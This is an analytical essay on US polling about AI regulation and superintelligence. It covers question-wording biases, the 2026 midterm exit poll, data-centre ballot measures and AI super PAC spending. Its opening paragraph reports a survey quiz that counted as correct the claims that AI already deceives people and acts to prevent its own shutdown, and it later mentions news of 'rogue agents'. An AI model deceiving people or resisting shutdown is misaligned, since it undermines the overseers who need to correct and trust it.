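In Bryson Gillette's survey, 72% of the respondents who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest. People may become more cautious as they learn more, but the correlation partly reflects how the quiz was scored. It counted as correct the answers that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, and people who believe those things are likely to want limits on AI whatever else they know.

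#### The habit of agreeing

Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster reads out, a habit called acquiescence. The highest figures in the AI Policy Institute's poll came from agree-or-disagree questions. In those questions, 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, and 84% agreed that losing control was a serious risk and that Congress should ensure the risk was addressed. The second statement combines two claims, so a voter who accepts the risk but distrusts Congress can't express both views with one answer.

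The institute didn't include a reversed statement, such as "companies should be free to build AI smarter than humans", which would have shown how much of the 82–86% came from a habit of agreeing. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* describes an older survey with the same weakness. There, 63% of respondents agreed that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence, but they were given no alternative to choose.

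The Bryson Gillette poll shows signs of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. Among those with the lowest quiz scores, 39% supported unrestricted development, although an immediate pause was one of their three favourite approaches.

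#### What the pollster says first

A pollster who explains a policy before asking about it measures a reaction to the explanation. Moore cites a poll on airport body scanners that summarized both sides' arguments and found 64% in support, 32% opposed and only 4% unsure. He argues that such results predict, at best, what people would think if everyone heard the same arguments in the same words.

In 2023, Rethink Priorities tested how the wording of the question affected support for an AI pause. YouGov had found 58–61% in support and 19–23% opposed, depending on the wording. One of YouGov's versions mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause. Rethink Priorities instead wrote that "some" had signed and added that others disagreed. Support in its poll was lower, at 51%, with 25% opposed and 20% neutral.

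The more balanced wording may have lowered support by up to 10 points, though the two organizations also used different samples. But one of YouGov's versions included a short statement of opposition and still got 60% support. A single opposing sentence seems to have a small effect, at least when the policy is new to people.

In July and August 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults about five regulatory proposals before Congress and gave them the case against regulation. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals.

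The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. This range is only weak evidence that wording matters, because the questions also covered different policies, from voluntary testing to mandatory standards. The lowest figure came from a question about testing that the federal government was already doing with AI companies, which 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported. When the choice was simply between required and voluntary review, 70% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans chose required review. Some Democrats may have been less supportive of the existing testing because the Trump administration was involved.

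#### Embarrassing answers

People might also hide views that they think sound foolish, and they may be more honest about others than about themselves. Rethink Priorities therefore asked respondents to guess how many other Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% said they believed it themselves. Some respondents may have understated their fears, or they may have guessed badly. The results give no sign that people exaggerate their fear to please a pollster, but the check covered beliefs about extinction, not support for a law.

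#### What people picture when they hear "AI"

Two 2025 polls seemed to conflict. Ipsos found Americans split, 42% to 41%, on whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, while Pew found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* put the Ipsos question to 500 adults and had an AI interviewer ask what they were thinking of when they answered.

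Most respondents had thought only about AI's effects on individuals, such as saving time at work. Of these, 62% saw more benefits and 10% disagreed. The other 36% of respondents had considered AI's effects on society, and of these only 31% saw more benefits and 39% disagreed. A pollster who mentions bioweapons or loss of control directs respondents' attention to the effects on society, about which opinion is more negative.

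The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Second Raven didn't assign people to think one way or the other, so those who already disliked AI may have been more likely to mention society. Overall, 50% agreed and 20% disagreed, and the share who disagreed was about half that in the Ipsos poll it was meant to reproduce.

#### Who pays for the poll

Support for regulating AI may depend more on how a poll describes AI than on who sponsors the poll. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that 58% of Americans agreed that government should strictly regulate AI. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating it. The Future of Life Institute found about 15 points more support, with 73% favouring heavily regulated development. This is some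 evidence that sponsors with a cause report more support for it, but the institute's respondents had also read descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI.

A sponsor's cause doesn't always predict its poll's results. Demand Progress, a progressive group that wants tougher rules, reported in *Instead of Listening to Americans, Ted Cruz and Big Tech Want to Move Fast and Break People* that 57% favoured more government oversight of AI companies even if progress were slower. Gallup, working with a group that promotes American competitiveness, found 80% support for a similar trade-off. Gallup asked about *maintaining* safety rules, and people may be more willing to support keeping rules than adding them.

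The AI Policy Institute says that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results. This is useful evidence about the quality of the institute's panel, but not about whether the questions were fair, because YouGov asked the same ones.

### The charge that AI polling is propaganda

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank sceptical of heavy technology regulation, made the most detailed criticism of an AI poll. The poll, by the Democratic firm Blue Rose Research (2026), surveyed 6,594 people through web panels in March.

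ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* makes several charges:

- The poll's stated purpose was to find messages that increase support for Democrats.
- It forced people to choose between helping workers and letting technology companies profit while eliminating jobs, as if no policy could help both.
- It introduced an economy "already rigged for the elite" as background, then presented 64% agreement as a finding.
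- It tested an advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, which ITIF says has no credible basis.
- It gave more prominence to the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful than to the near-even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) about AI's future.

The criticisms of the message tests are convincing, because people's agreement with a grievance that the pollster supplied reveals little about what they thought beforehand. The last charge is weaker, because someone can be optimistic about AI in general and still expect superintelligence to do harm, and Blue Rose published both results. Also, when Blue Rose asked a plain question about pace, 57% said too fast, slightly below the shares that Pew and AP-NORC found.

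ITIF's objections apply to some of the policy polls more than others. The AI Policy Institute says it presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", and several of its questions did give supporters and critics a sentence each. But the three questions that compared standards, a ban and no regulation in pairs mentioned bioweapons and loss of control, but not innovation, jobs or China, so respondents saw no argument for "no regulation". This probably made the 78–8 result too lopsided. When the institute asked about mandatory safety tests and included the opposing case, the result was 71% to 13%.

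Bryson Gillette was more even-handed. It asked about both the benefits and the risks of superhuman AI, and told respondents that proponents expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. But it also told them that many AI researchers think AI could go from expert-level to superhuman in only weeks or months, without mentioning researchers who disagree. We would need the full question to judge the Data for Progress result fairly.

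### What people would give up for safety

People can easily support AI safety when a poll question mentions no drawback, so some pollsters include one. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. Among Democrats, 88% chose the rules, as did 79% of Republicans. The question didn't specify which rules, or how much slower AI would develop.

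In most polls, voters reject the usual argument in Washington against limits, which is that China would overtake the United States. Only 2 in 10 preferred rapid development in the December Fox News poll, even though the question gave staying ahead of countries like China as the reason for it. After hearing that some leaders wanted to stay ahead of foreign competitors, 69% of respondents in the AI Policy Institute's June poll wanted the government to focus more on safety review, and 19% wanted it to focus more on helping American companies develop AI quickly.

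Change Research went further in its April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, suggesting that the country might lose its lead. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority still preferred stricter rules. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, though by a smaller margin than among Democrats or independents.

An older AI Policy Institute poll reported in Time found that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans already preferred a careful, controlled approach over racing to be first. In another older poll, from America's New Majority Project, more people agreed than disagreed that the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI would endanger American safety more than rapid development at home would. Mentioning the party softened support for restrictions, although rapid development remained a minority position.

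Voters also don't want the United States to fall behind China in AI. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. They may not see a conflict between this and limiting AI, since some policies seem to serve both aims. For example, 64% in the AI Policy Institute's poll supported export controls on AI software and hardware, and 16% opposed them.

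The poll questions always describe the downsides of limits vaguely. They mention "potentially" losing the lead but not a Chinese superintelligence, and "more slowly" but not a lost job or a smaller pension. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), on a poll by the nonprofit Fathom, describes people as conflicted about how far regulation should go. Opponents of a real bill would describe its downsides much more specifically than these pollsters did.

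### Acting alone or with other countries

A ban in one country could drive development elsewhere, so an effective ban would probably need international agreement. Opinion on international agreement depends unusually strongly on the wording. Fox News (2026) found in May that 51% of voters favoured coordinating AI regulation with other countries and 49% favoured acting independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured independence.

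The AI Policy Institute presented arguments for and against shared safety standards, and 55% of respondents supported the standards while 26% opposed them. Even Republicans supported them, by 49% to 33%. The question compared the standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation and mentioned "allies". Gallup also mentioned allies when it asked how to develop AI: 42% wanted to work with a broad group of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a few of the closest allies, and 14% alone. The results suggest that many Republicans object to foreign influence in general but not to cooperation with friendly countries. A treaty on superintelligence would have to include China, and none of these questions measured support for cooperating with China.

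### An experiment on what matters most

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) avoided several of these wording problems by having people compare complete proposals. It surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical regulations for AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and chose one from each pair.

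The proposals differed in three ways: whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Varying these features at random, a design called a conjoint experiment, lets the researchers work out how much each one affects people's choices. The design also avoids giving respondents a statement they might agree with out of habit.

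Whether a proposal aimed at safety or innovation had the largest effect on people's choices. They chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44% of the time. This 12-point gap understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time. Who wrote the rules and at what level had effects only about a quarter as large.

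A 61–39 split shows a clear preference, but a much weaker one than Gallup's 80–9. The average includes countries where people cared less about safety than Americans did, and the experiment had no "unsure" answer and included inattentive people. Still, the contrast suggests that people favor safety less strongly when they have to weigh it against other features of a law. American respondents also preferred government rules to company rules but had no clear preference between national and international ones. Political ideology made little difference. The experiment didn't cover frontier AI or superintelligence, so it is evidence of a general preference for safety but can't show whether people want a ban.

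### Whom voters want as regulator

More voters want government in charge than industry, but a poll can obscure this by listing parts of government separately. When Fox News gave voters five options in December 2025, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. Industry came first only because the 61% who chose government were split among three parts of it. When the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between the two, 62% preferred government-led safety standards and 24% preferred company-led ones.

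Many people also want companies to help make the rules. Gallup let respondents choose more than one answer, and 54% said the government should make rules for AI companies, while 53% said companies should work together on shared rules. Only 16% said each company should make its own. For safety testing, 72% wanted independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies.

Bryson Gillette's respondents most often chose international scientific organizations and national regulatory agencies to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. Technology companies came fourth overall but first among people with the lowest quiz scores.

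This support for outside experts may reflect doubts about government. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 44% of adults trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47% had little or no trust that it would. A law that sets government standards but leaves testing to independent experts would fit these answers better than one that has a single agency do both.

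## How much AI weighed in the 2026 midterms

In the November 2026 exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. A few weeks earlier, 3% of voters had told NBC News that AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country. Both figures can be right, because a voter can weigh many issues but name only one as the most important. Neither figure shows how many people voted differently because of AI.

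An issue changes a person's vote only if the candidates disagree on it, the voter knows they disagree, and she cares about it more than about their other differences. A Republican who wants strict AI standards but chooses candidates based on immigration gives her representative little reason to support those standards.

Even a small group of voters who choose only on AI could decide a close race. Suppose 3% of voters do so and split 70 to 30 for the candidate who promises tougher limits, when they would otherwise have split evenly. That candidate's lead grows by 0.03 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. The 70–30 split is invented for illustration.

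### Why some measures give 3% and others 56%

An open-ended question is the hardest test for an issue because people have to think of the issue themselves. In July, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults by telephone to name the country's most important problem. Fewer than 0.5%, or about six people at most, gave an answer that Gallup filed under "advancement of computers/technology", the nearest category to AI. The government or poor leadership was named by 28%, and the cost of living by 11%. An earlier release from Gallup (2026) shows the technology category at 1% or less in every month from November 2025 to May 2026.

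Gallup's July interviews ended on the 19th, too early to reflect much of the summer's news about rogue agents. NBC's 3%, reported by the libertarian magazine Reason, comes from October. The two polls don't give a clean before-and-after comparison, because NBC counted voters and its category was AI data centres. Open-ended questions can also understate concern about an issue. Someone who expects AI to take her job may answer "jobs", which Gallup would count under unemployment.

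An issue can score highly much more easily in ratings questions, where the pollster names each issue in turn and asks how important or worrying it is. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports ratings from 5,062 adults surveyed around the start of October. Half were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, slightly more than the 48% who were very concerned about people being unable to find work. But 74% were very concerned about petrol and energy prices, and 73% about the price of food and consumer goods.

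Polls find more concern about AI when they ask people to rate issues than when they ask an open-ended question, mainly because someone rating ten issues can call all ten crucial. Gallup's open-ended answers in July added up to 133%, so the average respondent named about 1.3 problems, and naming AI meant leaving out another. Rating questions also remind respondents that the issue exists.

General discontent can also push ratings up. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that voters in an October Gallup poll rated the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as the most important midterm issues. Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. Some of that gap surely reflects anger at the party in power, so a high rating for AI in 2026 may partly measure how unhappy a voter was in general.

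Some pollsters have people pick a few issues from a list. In Jain's survey, 6% put AI among their top two issues. *Inflation Tops US Voter Concerns* (Rowland, 2026) reports an October poll of 2,527 registered voters, who could choose three issues out of 21. Inflation got 46%, and the national debt, together with government spending, got 13% in a year when the federal deficit reached $2 trillion. The debt is less abstract than losing control of a superintelligence, but Karlyn Bowman, who has studied public opinion since the 1970s, told Rowland that the debt is too abstract for people to think about in their daily lives, whereas they feel prices directly.

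| Method | Survey | Result for AI | Highest result for another issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question, most important problem | Gallup, July 2026 | Under 0.5% (computers and technology) | 28% (government, poor leadership) |
| Single most important issue | NBC News, October 2026, in Reason | 3% (AI data centres) | Cost of living (a plurality) |
| Top two issues | The Argument, May–June 2026, in Jain | 6% | – |
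| Concern, each item rated separately | Pew Research Center, September–October 2026 | 50% very concerned (AI in the economy) | 74% (petrol and energy prices) |
| Factor in the vote, each item rated separately | Exit poll, November 2026 | 23% crucial, 33% major (AI and data centres) | About 90% crucial or major (corruption) |

A conjoint experiment, the design that Lundgren and Tallberg used to study regulations, comes closer to a real vote because respondents have to trade one issue against another. They choose between two invented candidates, and the researcher estimates how much support a candidate gains by promising, say, mandatory testing rather than something on health care. Even this probably overstates the effect, because invented candidates have no record, face no opposing advertising, and often have no party label.

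### The exit poll

The research firm SSRS interviewed nearly 80,000 voters for the November exit poll. Of these, 23% called AI and data centres crucial to their vote and 33% called them a major factor. Government corruption and the cost of living rated far higher on the same scale, with about nine in ten voters considering each at least a major factor (CBS News, 2026). Asked to pick one issue from a list, voters most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy.

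NBC, CNN and CBS each published the finding about data centres, but almost certainly from one survey, so their reports don't corroborate one another. SSRS (2025) lists all three among the six news organizations that used its Voter Poll in the 2025 elections, along with ABC, Fox and the Associated Press. Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026) confirms that SSRS ran the 2026 exit polls for a consortium of major US media. NBC and CNN gave identical percentages, and CBS's "over half" fits them. The AP gives a larger sample, of more than 100,000, so the members may not all use exactly the same interviews.

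SSRS combines interviews at polling places with thousands conducted before election day, and later weights the answers to match the actual result (Edwards-Levy, 2025, *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*). Edwards-Levy advises treating the figures as estimates, especially the early ones. Chance error is hardly a concern here, though, because a simple random sample would have a margin of error of about 0.3 points if all 80,000 people had answered the question.

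The wording is a much bigger problem, because the question tied AI to data centres. A voter angry about a building site near her house and a voter afraid of human extinction could both have answered "crucial". News outlets also paraphrase the question differently. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) refers to "AI data centers", Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* refers only to data centres, and Lau and colleagues refer to "AI and data centers".

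### Electricity bills or fear of AI

In the exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a data centre in their community, and CBS News found majorities opposed in urban, suburban and rural areas of every state it singled out. In May, about two months before the Hugging Face breach, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that seven in ten adults were already opposed, including 48% of all adults who were strongly opposed. The breach therefore can't explain most of the opposition.

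People say they oppose data centres mainly for local reasons. CBS News polling earlier in the year traced the scepticism to perceived effects on the environment and resources, although more people expected data centres to help local tax revenue than to hurt it. The magazine Reason describes electricity prices as voters' primary concern, and Quinnipiac found the same in March among opponents of a local centre. A frontier safety law would not address any of these complaints.

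Some evidence suggests that dislike of AI itself also contributes to opposition to data centres. CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good oppose a data centre in their community, while those who think it will help society are more open to one. This correlation could arise because people who dislike AI oppose the buildings that run it, because fights over data centres turn people against AI, or because a general distrust of large technology companies produces both opinions.

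In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, opposition to a local data centre fell from 57% to 38% when its AI systems would be subject to guardrails. Since the building was the same, the drop suggests that about a third of opponents objected at least partly to unregulated AI. The institute campaigns for regulation, and its wording may have enlarged the drop, so a third is probably too high.

Even those who object to AI may be worried about something other than loss of control. Brendan Steinhauser heads the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that might be expected to stress catastrophic risk. He told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres symbolise voters' fear of being replaced by AI, losing their livelihoods and paying more for energy. Quinnipiac University found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival, but this does not show that the concern affected anyone's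 vote.

### Texas, Ohio and the ballot measures

Lau and colleagues count at least 259 House seats for the Democrats and 173 for the Republicans. Democrats also won the Senate and took six governorships from Republicans. With a national swing that large, almost any issue Democratic candidates campaigned on can appear to have helped them win.

CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on President Trump, whose approval stood at 38% in early exit polls. Most voters thought that his tariffs had hurt the economy and that military action against Iran had been the wrong decision. CBS News also reported that most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats, but so did most voters overall, so this would have been true even if data centres had not affected anyone's vote. Most Republicans also opposed a local data centre, and they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

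#### The governor's race in Texas

Commentators who attribute the Democratic wins to data centres often start with Texas. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, said in 2025 that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as opposition grew, he announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that Texas was still issuing some, and the state shut down its automatic permit system. Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who called Abbott's halt a pause "in name only" and promised a moratorium on construction, defeated him in the election.

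Abbott's change of position shows that he thought the issue could lose him votes. It may well have done so, but he lost by too much for anyone to say with confidence that it caused his defeat. Steinhauser, who managed a Republican Senate campaign in Texas in 2014, thinks an earlier and stronger stand might have helped Abbott, but finds it hard to say that he would have won.

Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate, also turned against data centres late and also lost. His defeat suggests a broader cause than one governor's record on permits. According to WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026), about six in ten Hispanic voters in Texas supported Paxton's opponent, James Talarico, after splitting more evenly between Trump and Kamala Harris in 2024. Hispanic voters also moved towards Democrats nationally, so Texas would probably have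 shifted a long way without any dispute over data centres.

#### The Senate race in Ohio

In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted after a campaign that dwelt on Husted's vote for tax breaks for data centre developers. The president of the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, credits the issue with helping Brown win, though he has an interest in saying so. Earlier in the year, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for the Senate, had warned that data centres were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck", which is more persuasive because it came from Husted's own side.

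The committee's warning is good evidence that the issue hurt Husted, but weak evidence that it caused his defeat. Democrats also gained Senate seats in Kansas, Iowa and North Carolina, and young voters moved towards them in every state where they gained a seat. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), an AP story, reports that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all had hard-line positions on data centres. But those states are where the industry has been building, so candidates there had the most reason to talk about it. A better test would compare the swing in otherwise similar counties with and without a planned data centre.

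#### Campaign advertising

Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, according to an analysis posted on X and cited by Reason. The magazine suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so Democrats had little room to set themselves apart on the issue. Campaigns may also have used the message more in difficult districts, where any Democrat would have done worse.

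Before the election, operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* that messages attacking data centres were performing poorly with voters. This is an informal judgement, but campaigns test their messages and have a strong incentive to keep the ones that work.

#### The local ballot measures

The ballot measures avoid most of these difficulties, because people voted on data centres separately from party and president. Most of the 41 local measures were bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning. Voters sided against data centres on all but one measure according to Nazzaro and Frazin, or all but two according to Reason, which is at least 95% of the measures on either count.

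The measures weren't from a random sample of places. Ohio alone had 21 of them, and residents are most likely to organize a vote where a project already threatens them and they expect to win. Still, the results show that people who have a direct say will pass binding local restrictions on data centres, as well as support restrictions in polls. None of the measures covered how developers train or test models.

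### Which party voters trust on AI

In the AP-NORC poll of late September, 39% of adults trusted neither party on AI. The election gave little sign that Democrats had won them over. In the exit poll figures on overall opinion of the parties, cited in the National Memo's *Beyond Midterm's 'Blue Wave'* (2026), 59% of voters viewed Republicans unfavourably and 54% viewed Democrats unfavourably.

Because a large group of voters trusts neither party on AI, either party might gain voters by building a reputation for handling it well, and the other couldn't easily win them back. On most issues, one party starts with an advantage and the other prefers to change the subject, but neither party needs to avoid AI yet.

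The same distrust also reduces the political reward for passing a law. People who trust neither party may assume that industry wrote the bill, or may never hear that it passed, while an AI company that moves jobs elsewhere will tell voters whom to blame. Some of the 39% rarely vote, so a party gains little by pleasing them. If both parties back the same limit, as both turned against data centres in Texas, neither can campaign on it.

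A party can also lose votes by seeming to care about the wrong thing. The National Memo cites a survey by More in Common, an organization that studies political division, in which Republican voters ranked the cost of living first but didn't list it among the subjects their party focused on. After the 2024 election, a Democratic polling group found a similar complaint about Harris: many voters thought she cared more about cultural issues than about the middle class. A party that spent the spring of 2027 on superintelligence while petrol prices stayed high would risk the same criticism, so its leaders would have good reason to present AI bills as measures about jobs and household costs.

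### A mandate for AI regulation or for limits on data centres

Lau and colleagues, citing the exit poll, write that voters appear to have given lawmakers "a mandate to address AI policy". Adam Kovacevich, who runs the centre-left technology policy group Chamber of Progress, told Nazzaro and Frazin that the election was about Trump and his economy, and that calling it an AI or data centre election was "wish-casting".

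Kovacevich is right about what decided the election, but he is too dismissive of data centres as an issue. Voters restricted them almost everywhere they had the chance, several winning candidates had promised restrictions, and politicians who had welcomed the industry changed their minds during the campaign. Midterms rarely produce a clearer mandate on a secondary issue, though this one is mainly for governors and local officials, who control permits and zoning.

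The case for a mandate on frontier AI is much weaker. It rests on one exit poll question that mixed two subjects, and on polls that show broad support but don't measure its effect on votes. In Quinnipiac's September survey, for example, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A member of Congress can reasonably conclude from such figures that voting for mandatory standards would be politically safe. But reluctant legislators are moved by the risk of losing votes, and nothing in the midterm results shows that opposing the standards would carry that risk.

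Data centre limits can affect frontier AI indirectly, since developers need the computing power. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants AI safety rules, called Hinojosa's victory "truly earth-shaking" because so much data centre construction is in Texas. A moratorium there could slow developers or raise their costs. But they could build in other states or abroad, and the moratorium would not require them to test their models or report incidents.

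How much AI matters to voters could also change quickly. Jain compares the issue to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans once it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that AI would need a crisis to become as important to voters. The Hugging Face breach doesn't seem to have been such a crisis, since three months later the cost of living was still far ahead of AI data centres as voters' top issue.

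## Campaign money and lobbying on both sides

Super PACs concerned with AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Two rival networks did most of the spending. One wants light federal rules that override state laws, and the other wants stricter safeguards.

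Lawmakers seem to lose few votes by opposing a popular safety law, so they may have more to fear from the industry's money if they support one.

### Why a small group can outweigh a majority

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often beat much larger ones. When a law benefits everyone, people get the benefit whether or not they helped pass it, so most leave the work to others. In a small group, a single member may have enough at stake to pay for a whole campaign.

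Suppose, as an invented example, that a safety law would be worth $100 to each of 250 million adults and would cost each of five companies $2 billion. The public would gain $25 billion and the companies would lose $10 billion. If one company could cut the law's chances by one percentage point, it would save $20 million on average (0.01 × $2 billion), so a $10 million campaign would pay for itself. An adult who gave $50 to support the law would hardly change the odds. The problem remains even when the personal stake is larger, because someone who thinks the law would save her life is still protected if other people get it passed.

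The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on few people or many. The costs of a frontier safety law fall on few, while its benefits are spread across many. Wilson thought such laws could pass, but usually only when a politician or campaigner roused the public, often after a scandal. Data centres are different because they also impose concentrated costs on their neighbours, which may help explain why the local ballot measures succeeded.

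Olson's argument holds for frontier AI only if the companies want roughly the same thing and lawmakers fear the companies' money more than they fear voters. The 2026 campaign gives reasons to doubt both conditions.

### The two networks and their money

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Its main donors are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's two founders, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife Anna. It advocates a single national framework that would override state AI laws (known as preemption). One affiliate, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans.

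Public First launched a few months later to oppose it. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First. It too has a PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, doesn't have to disclose its donors.

Leading the Future says it has raised far more than its main committee's filings show. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported the network's own total in the spring, and Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), an NPR story, gave a lower figure in June. On the other side, Public First Action says it has raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

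UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* cites a TechCrunch count of Leading the Future's spending on primary campaigns. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that both networks together spent $50.7 million on primaries, which leaves about $23 million for Public First after subtracting Leading the Future's share. Stan takes Leading the Future's general-election figure from WIRED, and the newsletter HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, repeats Sledge's figure for Public First.

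| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, by its own account | Over $140 million by spring 2026 | Over $80 million by 30 June 2026 |
| Raised, by outside count | Over $75 million by June 2026 | No full figure |
| Spent on primaries | $27.4 million | About $23 million |
| Spent on the general election | About $10 million | $1.1 million by 26 October |

Leading the Future's total may include pledges, or money held by a nonprofit in its network. Accounts don't fully agree, as *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) attributes a figure of $125 million to election filings. The Brockmans cancelled a second gift of $25 million after criticism from OpenAI employees who favour stricter regulation, according to Newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει* (2026), a Greek summary of a MarketWatch story.

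Anthropic gave Public First $20 million and then another $20 million in July, though reports often mention only the first gift. Anthropic (2026) states that neither gift may be used to influence any candidate's election. This restriction has less effect than it appears to, because Public First can spend the gifts on public education and use other donations for campaigns. The filings Koltai examined show that the nonprofit passed about $24 million to its super PACs, and voters can't find out who donated that money.

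### The primaries

On 3 March, candidates backed by Leading the Future won all three of the House primaries covered in Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). The group had spent $750,000 on Chris Gober and $500,000 on Jessica Steinmann, both in Texas, and $500,000 on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. All three were Republicans in Republican-leaning districts. Axios thought they were all but guaranteed to win in November, but Buckhout lost.

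Public First's results that night were mixed. Three of its Texas candidates, two Republicans and a Democrat, went to runoffs. In North Carolina it spent $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, who led by little more than 1,000 votes and eventually won. If either network's money decided a primary, hers is a likely case, because a small effect would have been enough.

The two networks fought hardest over New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary on 23 June would probably decide the seat. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Public First's network spent about $13 million for him, according to HR NEWS. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts the total spent for him at $19 million, including spending by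 other groups that favour regulation.

Bores lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, by about 39% to 35%. But Lasher had also sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, so Leading the Future did not get a friendlier member of Congress. Its money may not have caused Bores's defeat either, since Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

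Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him. Calvin attributes Bores's rise to a backlash against the attacks. Ads supporting Bores could explain the rise just as well, because his supporters outspent Leading the Future.

### Why a win rate says little

By early July, Leading the Future had won 25 of the 26 decided primaries in which it supported a candidate, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Public First had won every race except Bores's. But after looking at 35 elections in late June, Rogelberg concluded that AI companies were getting very little for their money. A near-perfect record is weak evidence of influence if a group mostly supports people who would have won anyway, and Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of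 Progress told her that the AI groups usually back incumbents.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how this works for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, for a total of 84 out of 92 (91%). If its money had no effect and it had picked a side in each competitive race by tossing a coin, it would have expected 74 + 9 = 83 wins (90%). About half of the $154.5 million it spent backed losing candidates.

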